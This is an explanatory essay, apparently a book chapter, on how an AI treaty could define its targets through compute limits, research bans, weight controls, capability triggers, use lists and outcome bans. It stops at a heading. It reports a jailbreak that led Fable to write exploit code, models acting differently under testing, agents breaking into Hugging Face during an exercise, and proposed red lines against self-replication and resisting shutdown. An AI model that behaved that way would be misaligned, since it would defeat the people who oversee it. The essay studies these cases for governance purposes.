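If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, a treaty body could probably keep up by regularly lowering its compute limit. If it falls by a factor of 60, the body would have to regulate runs that a single H100 could finish in less than four days, which no inspectorate could find.

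The rates are very uncertain. Scher and colleagues take their yearly factor of 3 from Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their range was five to fourteen months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. There are also figures of 6 and 60, which may describe different things. A developer that wants to match an existing model can distil it or copy published methods, so the computation needed to catch up falls much faster than the computation needed to be first. A rate as high as 60 is more believable for catching up.

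Most estimates of this kind also measure how well models predict text or do on standard tests, which may improve faster or slower than the abilities a treaty is meant to address. And progress comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They fear such a jump more than steady progress because it could make an agreement ineffective with little warning.

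Lowering thresholds also has a drawback. Heim and Koessler note that better methods let poorer developers reach any given level of capability, so a regulator that lowers the threshold to keep up with the danger will also cover universities and start-ups. For a law that requires paperwork, this can be a reason to raise the threshold instead.

### Controlling methods as well

A treaty can also try to slow improvements in training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative.

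Their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if these would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways of training across scattered sites that inspectors do not monitor, or of evading the thresholds
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

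An international office would decide which of this research governments must monitor and report and which they must ban. The draft also forbids funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, stays unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

The draft also limits any training run above 10²² FLOP to a list of approved methods. Inspectors check the training code against the list before they let the run start. The list covers network designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, but not methods that don't change the model's weights, such as better prompts.

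A chemist can sell a new opioid until officials add it to the drug schedules, but under a list of approved methods, a developer cannot use a new training method in a large run until officials approve it. The treaty body therefore does not have to keep finding and banning substitutes. Inspectors who find an unlisted method in somebody's code also have evidence that forbidden research took place. The drawback is that harmless improvements have to wait too, and either the American or the Chinese inspector can block a run.

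The list does not cover small experiments, which can matter a great deal. Google's researchers reported training the larger version of the first transformer with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400 of the draft's monitoring level. Only the research ban would have covered that work.

### Objections to the research ban

The most obvious objection is that the ban would restrict freedom by making it a crime to publish or teach some mathematics and computer science. Scher and colleagues reply that governments have done this before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. It is still unsettled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

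Scher and colleagues concede that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. One of their examples, US export controls on encryption, supports the sceptics. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and relaxed the rule after strong encryption had become widely available abroad. Knowledge that companies everywhere want, and that anyone can test on an ordinary computer, is much harder to contain than bomb designs. AI methods fall between the two, since testing them at full scale takes many chips.

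They also mention the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed to voluntary limits on genetic engineering, including a ban on some of the most dangerous experiments. This example is more encouraging, but the biologists drew up those limits themselves, and many AI researchers do not believe their work is dangerous.

Defining the banned research is also difficult. The MIRI draft separates work on applications from work on general abilities, but nobody can always tell them apart in advance. "Attention Is All You Need," the first transformer paper, was mainly about machine translation, which looks like an application. The version of the research article on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is broader. It restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise abilities or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This leaves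 fewer loopholes but catches far more harmless work. The MIRI draft's "significantly" and "dramatically" restrict less research but leave scientists less sure what is legal. Scher and colleagues would have the international office answer researchers' questions and redraw the boundary as needed, so in practice a researcher might have to ask before starting.

Detection is probably the weakest part. Scher and colleagues rely on there being few people to watch. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and suggest that only a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations, while whistleblowers could get asylum and money. These measures might well expose a project with hundreds of staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences,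 and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed.

The best reply from the ban's supporters is that it does not need to catch everyone. Most researchers obey the law and want a salary and a reputation, and a secret group could not publish its results for others to build on. The ban would therefore probably slow progress a good deal even with some cheating. But it would not give either government much confidence that the other had no secret group.

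### Automated AI research as a named activity

All these checks depend on the researchers being people. If AI agents do the work, there is nobody to interview and no employment record to follow. The draft's ban would still apply, because governments must prevent banned research by anyone in their territory, but its detection methods would be much less useful.

Automated research could also speed up the gains in the table above. If it raised the yearly gain from 3-fold to 60-fold, a 10²⁴ run would match today's largest run after a year and a half instead of nearly six years. Scher and colleagues therefore want their halt to begin before such systems exist. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to be a concern, but such judgements quickly go out of date.

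Some proposals name the activity directly. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao called for a red line against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published the same year, would ban AI that improves other AI "at machine speed". Both would allow a human researcher to use an AI assistant, but neither specifies how much the human must do, so a researcher could give explicit approval to 500 experiments a day without reading them.

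Drafters could instead define the activity by the model's abilities. Anthropic's safety policy of May 2025 set one threshold at a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one at a model that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Crossing either threshold required stronger safeguards but did not by itself stop the research. The first threshold is easier to test than the second, which is closer to the danger but which people might recognise only after the acceleration had begun.

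A treaty could also limit the pace of the work without banning it, for instance by capping the chip-hours a company gives to research agents each month, or by requiring a person to review each result before the agents build on it. Either rule would be hard to check. An agent that improves training code uses chips much as one that repairs a shopping website does, so inspectors would have to examine what the agents were doing, which would expose the company's most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for forbidden research. Inspectors can restrict training by allowing only slow cables between chips, but research agents can still run over them.

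The MIRI draft already covers part of this activity. An agent would need the same approval as a human researcher to test an idea by training a model with more than 10²² FLOP. Agents could still run thousands of smaller experiments without approval, each using up to hundreds of times as much compute as the training run for the first transformer.

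## Naming models and their weights

Limits on training do not cover models that already exist. If a developer finishes a large training run the day before a treaty takes effect, it can still sell the model or use it privately, and a thief could still steal it. Drafters who want to cover finished models can name the file of weights, access to the running model, the model's trade name, or an ability, which would cover any model that has it.

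### What each name covers

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that can break into the control systems of power stations.

| What the rule names | A stolen copy | A fine-tuned version | The same model under a new name | A foreign customer using it online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights file | Covered | Covered if the rule includes altered weights | Covered | Not covered |
| Access to the running model | Not covered if the thief runs it alone | Depends on how the rule identifies the model | Depends on how the rule identifies the model | Covered |
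| The trade name | Covered, if anyone can prove what it is | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered if the rule mentions access |
| The ability | Covered | Covered if it still has the ability | Covered | Covered if the rule mentions access |

Weights are easy to move. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek's V3 takes up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in nine minutes.

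Inspectors could recognise a particular file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. But changing a single weight out of 671 billion gives a completely different hash. So does rounding the weights to save memory, which hardly affects what the model can do. A rule on weights therefore has to cover anything derived from the listed file, and somebody has to prove that a model was derived from it. This is feasible for a fine-tuned copy, since most of its weights stay close to the original's, but a smaller model distilled from the original's answers can have entirely different weights and look unrelated.

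A rule on weights also doesn't cover people who use the model over the internet. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary doesn't need the weights to benefit from a model, because it may be able to get code for a missile guidance system through a public website.

A rule that identifies models by trade name is the easiest kind to write and the easiest to evade, because companies choose the names. One model can have several names, and a company can change the model behind a name without telling anyone.

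### The January 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which extended US chip controls to most of the world, also added model weights to the export control list. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any used in fine-tuning. Sending these weights to any country would require a licence, which BIS would normally refuse except for exports to 18 close partners such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. Companies based in those countries or the United States could often do without a licence if they stored the weights securely.

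BIS called training computation a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained on chips made with US technology.

BIS exempted published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and it judged that the benefits of publication, for example to small research groups and translation companies, outweighed the risks for now. Anyone could also train a published model further without bringing it under the control, provided the added training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computation needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

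Another exemption covered closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model when a better one was free. The exemption kept the list of controlled models short, but it also let foreign companies shorten the list further by publishing strong models. If a Chinese developer had published a model as good as America's best, entry 4E091 would have covered almost nothing.

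The rule placed no new restriction on access through websites and apps. BIS wanted customers worldwide to keep using American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie noted soon afterwards that the government had not yet published a formal notice, so entry 4E091 was still in the regulations, though unenforced.

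### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Thirteen months later the same administration restricted two models by name. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

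Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and it had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening, but its older models stayed available.

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Neither power fits the order easily. The first concerns particular countries, but the order applied equally to Canadian civilians and Russian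 spies.

#### Whether giving access is an export

An even bigger legal problem was that people who use Fable online never receive the model. They send a question to Anthropic's computers and get an answer back. As with rented chips, BIS had long advised that remote use of software is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq, counts three BIS opinions with this advice, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the agency's website.

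Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that the government could defend its claim by arguing that access amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can use the answers for distillation. The essay casts doubt on this argument. A skilled programmer can similarly work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a customer's computer, yet the rules exempt that version when a company gives it to a foreigner inside the United States.

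In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face and distinguishes three things the government's order might control: model weights, dangerous answers, and access of any kind. Weights fit export law best, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, since customers never receive them. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contained, for example, the information needed to build an attack tool. Access of any kind is the broadest reading, and Anthropic's description of the order suggests it. To justify this reading, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards did not block the dangerous answers.

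On 23 June a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. Treaty drafters could avoid this dispute by listing "providing access" as a separate activity. But they would still face Anthropic's practical problem if the treaty treated users differently by nationality or country.

#### The government's case and the company's

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. With it, Fable identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official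 gave Axios a similar account, saying that the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

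Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable found a few minor flaws that were already known. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt all new frontier releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

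Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight it tried could write the code to exploit the single flaw. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no US order could recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position, and the government has not published its own assessment.

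The government's best argument is that a more serious jailbreak might follow. Anthropic had written that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak one day, meaning one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. It had also said that the model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other. An official who took both statements seriously could reasonably worry about a minor bypass three days after release. But that worry applies to any powerful model with imperfect safeguards, and it doesn't explain why the order named only one company's.

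#### The exemption and the lifting

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that there were more than 100, all American. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

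Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That order makes sense only because the government was now judging the users, having in effect replaced a list of forbidden models with a list of approved customers.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company had also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. The government may reimpose the control if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides for no hearing or appeal.

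### What naming one product achieved

The order came three days after the release and took effect within hours, whereas BIS had taken a year to respond to Nvidia's redesigned chips. Kessler told Congress that a letter to a single company needs no formal approval from the other departments that normally review export licences.

Even so, the order came too late to keep the model from the public. A government can name a product only once it knows the product exists, and by Anthropic's count hundreds of millions of people already had access to the model. The company could still withdraw it completely because customers did not have its weights. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would have achieved very little.

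The order also affected people who had not been accused of anything. Many companies had built Fable into their own software, sometimes under another label or as a backup for a different model. National Law Review advised them to search for these hidden connections, in case a tool was still sending requests to a suspended model. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the order hurt people who defend computer networks. European officials were frustrated to find that they depended on decisions made in Washington.

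In response to the order, the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to consider open-weight models. If customers followed Palantir's advice, the order will have moved them to models that no government can switch off.

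The order also influenced companies it did not name. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, although an executive order of 2 June had said government review of new models would be voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they ignored the voluntary route.

A treaty body would find it hard to copy this. The United States acted alone against one of its own companies, and people still suspected its motives, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after a dispute over military uses of its models. If American officials proposed listing a leading Chinese model, or Chinese officials an American one, the other side would probably see an attack on a competitor. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that the United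 States lacks both a standard way of judging a model's risk and remedies proportionate to that risk. Two rival governments would need both before either agreed to switch off its own country's best product.

### Open weights

Any list of closed models loses value as open-weight models catch up. Estimates of how far behind they are depend on the measure. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year, with a range of 5 to 22 months across tests. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

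Public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is, because developers can tune their models to do well on those tests. The gap can also vary by ability. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable on the flaws in the Amazon report, but Anthropic says those tasks did not involve the abilities that set Mythos apart. A treaty concerned with cyberattacks would need an estimate of the gap in that particular skill.

If the delay is three months and publication stays legal, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities out of general reach for about three months. The 18-day order on Fable fitted within that time, but a listing that governments take a year to negotiate would not. Even if the delay were one year, governments would agree on the listing just as it stopped being useful.

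Drafters could respond by forbidding developers to publish the weights of models above some level of size or ability. A treaty could achieve something here that US law can't, because China would have to bind its own developers, who publish many of the best open models. The ban would affect only future models, and it would hurt the researchers and small companies that BIS had in mind when it exempted published weights.

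For models already published, the treaty could combine the MIRI draft's limit on further training with limits on the chips that people need to run them. But someone with a few servers could still use a published model and cheaply undo any training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

### Capability triggers

Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick during the shutdown to ask whether he had measured every model against the same standard and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), in effect asked for a capability trigger, a rule that applies to any model with a specified ability.

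Drafters have good reasons to prefer such a rule. It covers the danger directly, regardless of how much computation went into a model or what the company calls it, and it treats American and Chinese companies alike.

But "able to break into power stations" is too vague for an inspector. The treaty would have to specify the test, the tools and time the model gets, the number of attempts and the pass mark. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds at an attack in 2 per cent of tries has about an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An attacker needs only one success and can often see at once whether an attack has worked, so a pass mark of 50 per cent on single attempts would miss this model.

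The rule must also say whether inspectors test the model with its safeguards on. Fable and Mythos are quite different products with their safeguards on, but the same model without them. Testing without safeguards makes sense for a rule on weights, because anyone who stole the weights would remove the safeguards. For a rule on public access, inspectors would want to know what an ordinary user can get, so they would leave the safeguards on and try to defeat them.

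#### Why nobody can test a model before training

Developers can forecast quite well how accurately a planned model will predict text, but they can't reliably forecast what it will be able to do. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company predicted the model's final error rate on text by using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. But on one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but it reversed the trend.

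Dangerous skills are probably harder to forecast than programming exercises, because they combine many steps. A break-in may require ten steps to go right. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time completes all ten in about 11 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each right 95 per cent of the time does so in about 60 per cent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which real ones are not, but it shows how steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden jump in the ability to complete the task.

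Even after a model is trained, a test shows only the minimum it can do, because someone may later find a better way of prompting it or give it better tools. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested.

Drafters therefore can't use a capability trigger to decide which training runs may start. They can use it to decide what happens to the finished model, such as whether the developer may publish the weights. To catch problems earlier, they could require developers to test partly trained copies at set points during a run, and to pause the run if a dangerous skill appears. That would not help if the skill appeared between two tests, or only after fine-tuning.

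#### The laboratories' own thresholds

The leading developers already use capability triggers for themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels for each main risk.

| Risk | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
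| Cyber | The model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help |

A model rated High must have safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development. A treaty could likewise use a model's level of ability to set the stage at which safeguards are required.

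Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required stricter safeguards for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 that month, the company asked small groups of people to draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and applied the stricter safeguards without concluding that it had. These included better protection of the weights against theft and filters on what users could ask, so a single threshold led to controls on both the weights and the use of the model.

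Treating doubt as a reason for caution would suit a treaty, since tests near a threshold will rarely be conclusive. But each company writes its own thresholds and judges its own results, and it can revise its policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Terms such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave a lot to the company's judgement, and a government under commercial pressure to clear its national champion would take advantage of the same vagueness.

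The US executive order of June 2026 would move part of this judgement to the state. It gave security officials 60 days to develop classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy makes the tests harder to cheat. But the United States could hardly use secret American tests to judge Chinese models under a treaty, and a realistic test of skill with biological weapons contains information that neither government wants the other to have. The two governments could agree on harmless substitutes, such as testing whether a model can plan work with a safe virus or break into a practice network, though the results would be weaker evidence of the real danger.

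## Naming products, uses, outcomes or developers

Capability triggers need tests that rival governments both trust, and no such tests exist yet. Drafters can avoid this problem by naming uses of AI, prohibited outcomes, or the organisations that build the models.

### Products and uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates uses of AI. It bans some and sets requirements for a longer list that it calls high-risk.

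| Part of the Act | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Harmful manipulation; exploiting people's age, disability or poverty; social scoring; predicting crimes from a personal profile alone; scraping faces to build recognition databases; inferring emotions at work or school; sorting people by race or beliefs from biometric data; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
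| Added prohibitions | AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare, policing, migration, courts and elections | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks | Medical devices, lifts, toys | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for the two high-risk groups were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law postponed both dates in July 2026, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage the risks, keep records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. Some entries on the high-risk list are quite precise. For example, the list includes software that scores people's creditworthiness but excludes software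 that detects financial fraud.

The main argument for listing uses is that harm depends on use. An employer may not use cameras and AI to infer whether its staff are angry, but an airline may use much the same equipment to notice that a pilot is falling asleep. A rule about the software would have to allow both or forbid both. A list of uses also allows oversight by people who already understand the dangers, such as the officials who approve medical devices.

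The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, which have no particular use until a customer chooses one. The AI Act classifies systems by the purpose that the seller states. A recruiter who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a high-risk system's maker without having seen the chatbot's training data. Even the EU found that a list of uses was not enough. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, contained no duties for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations, partly in response to ChatGPT.

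A rule about products can also start to apply too late. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on sale or into service. Its preamble adds that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always meet their obligations, so lawyers could dispute whether those obligations cover such a model if a company never releases it.

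In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, says the head of the US National Security Agency confirmed that it got into nearly all of "our classified systems" within hours. If that is accurate, the model was dangerous well before the public could use it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise also caused harm without being on sale.

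Drafters could count the developer's own use of a model as a use, but they would then have to decide which internal uses matter. The EU's list would not help them much, because it covers uses such as loan decisions and facial recognition, not internal ones such as having a model write the training code for its successor.

### Autonomous weapons as a treaty example

The AI Act exempts military systems. Governments have discussed one military use, weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts, such as landmines or blinding lasers. A new protocol needs consensus, so one government can block it. At the 2021 review conference, Japan, the United States and others blocked any step towards binding rules, according to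 The Japan Times (2021).

A group of government experts then spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The first element was a description of the weapon, which diplomats call a "characterisation" because "definition" sounds more final. Varella (2025) recounts in *Make It or Break It* that the delegations discussed the Chair's new version one Thursday in September 2025 and a Red Cross proposal on the weapon's critical functions the next day.

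The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its characterisation differs from the one in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft from the previous December.

| Part of the description | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the weapon and its other components | "functionally integrated" | "operating together" |
| What the system can do | Identify, select and engage a target | The same, "in a way that results in loss of life" |
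| Human role | No operator intervenes in these tasks | No human operating the system intervenes |

The change in the first row could cover much more equipment. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was probably not "functionally integrated" with it, but the two do operate together. The group's Chair said that the new wording means the same as the old and avoids a term that delegations understood differently. Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged, because modern armies connect many sensors and computers, and which of them picks the target can change from one attack to the next. Any of them might then count as part of a weapon and need a legal review.

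The words "capable of" matter even more. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the Chair said that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design. A manufacturer therefore can't take a drone out of scope by calling it a radar-hunter if it can also kill people without an operator. On this reading, an automatic mode would presumably count even if the army keeps it switched off.

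The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, which leaves armies free to use laser range-finders that might damage someone's eyes. A design test suits equipment with an obvious innocent use, but it requires evidence of what the designers intended.

The experts also had to decide how much a human can choose before a weapon stops counting as autonomous. The Chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that soldiers have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system selects targets within it, the weapon remains in scope. A missile sent to find any tank in a valley would therefore be covered, but one sent against a column that its crew had already identified probably would not be.

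#### A broad description with weak duties

AI that only recommends targets is the most obvious gap in scope. Israel has reportedly used such systems in Gaza. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that an earlier version of the experts' text would not cover them. The September wording probably doesn't either if an officer approves each attack, because a human has still intervened, even if the officer has only a few seconds and no independent information.

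The duties were modest even in the December draft. It prohibited weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war, but such weapons are already illegal. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. These limits would be useful, but the draft contained no figures, and most of the measures were things states "should" do. A capability test probably covers air-defence systems that many navies already have, so a strict ban on everything it covers would have little chance of consensus.

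Some who wanted a stronger text said it was weakened further in the last days. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement. Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Governments could agree on what an autonomous weapon is partly because the agreement did not require them to give up any such weapons.

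The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a much firmer rule with a narrower scope. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only military objectives "by nature", such as a tank, not a bridge that an army happens to be using. A weapon's design would matter again, but only for the ban.

#### The review conference of November 2026

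The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

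The talks ran into the early hours of 21 November and produced a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. The experts have two years and will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

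The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", and it is more than the 2021 conference produced. But after more than ten years, the parties have described the weapon without agreeing on what to forbid. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Those states could write a treaty in another forum by majority vote, as supporters of the landmine ban did in 1997, but the United States and Russia would very likely stay out.

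An AI treaty that names a use could run into similar trouble. The object here was fairly narrow and missiles were familiar to everyone involved, but negotiators still disagreed over which components belong to the object and how much a person must do. A treaty on "AI in critical infrastructure" would raise the same two questions for power stations, hospitals and banks.

### Banning an outcome

Some proposals would ban outcomes rather than list prohibited uses. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Hundreds of prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. As of late November 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

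The campaign suggests two kinds of red lines. Some concern how people use AI, such as letting it decide on a nuclear launch or using it for mass surveillance. A government can obey these by not using AI for those tasks. Others concern what a system can do, such as replicating itself without permission or continuing to run after people try to shut it down. A developer may not know that it has crossed one of these lines until its system does something prohibited.

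Bans on outcomes work best when outsiders can detect the outcome and survive it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion, whatever the design of the device. The treaty is still not in force, but its network of seismic stations detected all six of North Korea's tests. Governments could respond after each test, but they may not be able to respond after an AI system escapes human control.

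This difficulty is greatest for a ban on superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Susan Rice, a Democratic former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The wording is simple enough to unite people who would disagree on almost any regulation, but a treaty would have to define superintelligence and specify who measures the consensus and how much of it is enough.

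An advantage of naming the outcome is that drafters don't have to predict how somebody will achieve it. Scher and colleagues worry that an agreement covering only machine learning would encourage researchers to look for other kinds of AI. Article I of their draft agreement therefore forbids states to develop superintelligence "by any means", or to permit activities that materially advance towards it.

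Miotti also wants to ban the result, but his account of how to enforce the ban focuses on inputs, namely the small number of chip suppliers and the large data centres visible by satellite. He cites researchers who used free images to follow the construction of one such centre in the United Arab Emirates. He concedes that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years. Even a ban that names no inputs therefore seems to need a list of them, at least for inspectors to use.

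#### The definition in the MIRI draft

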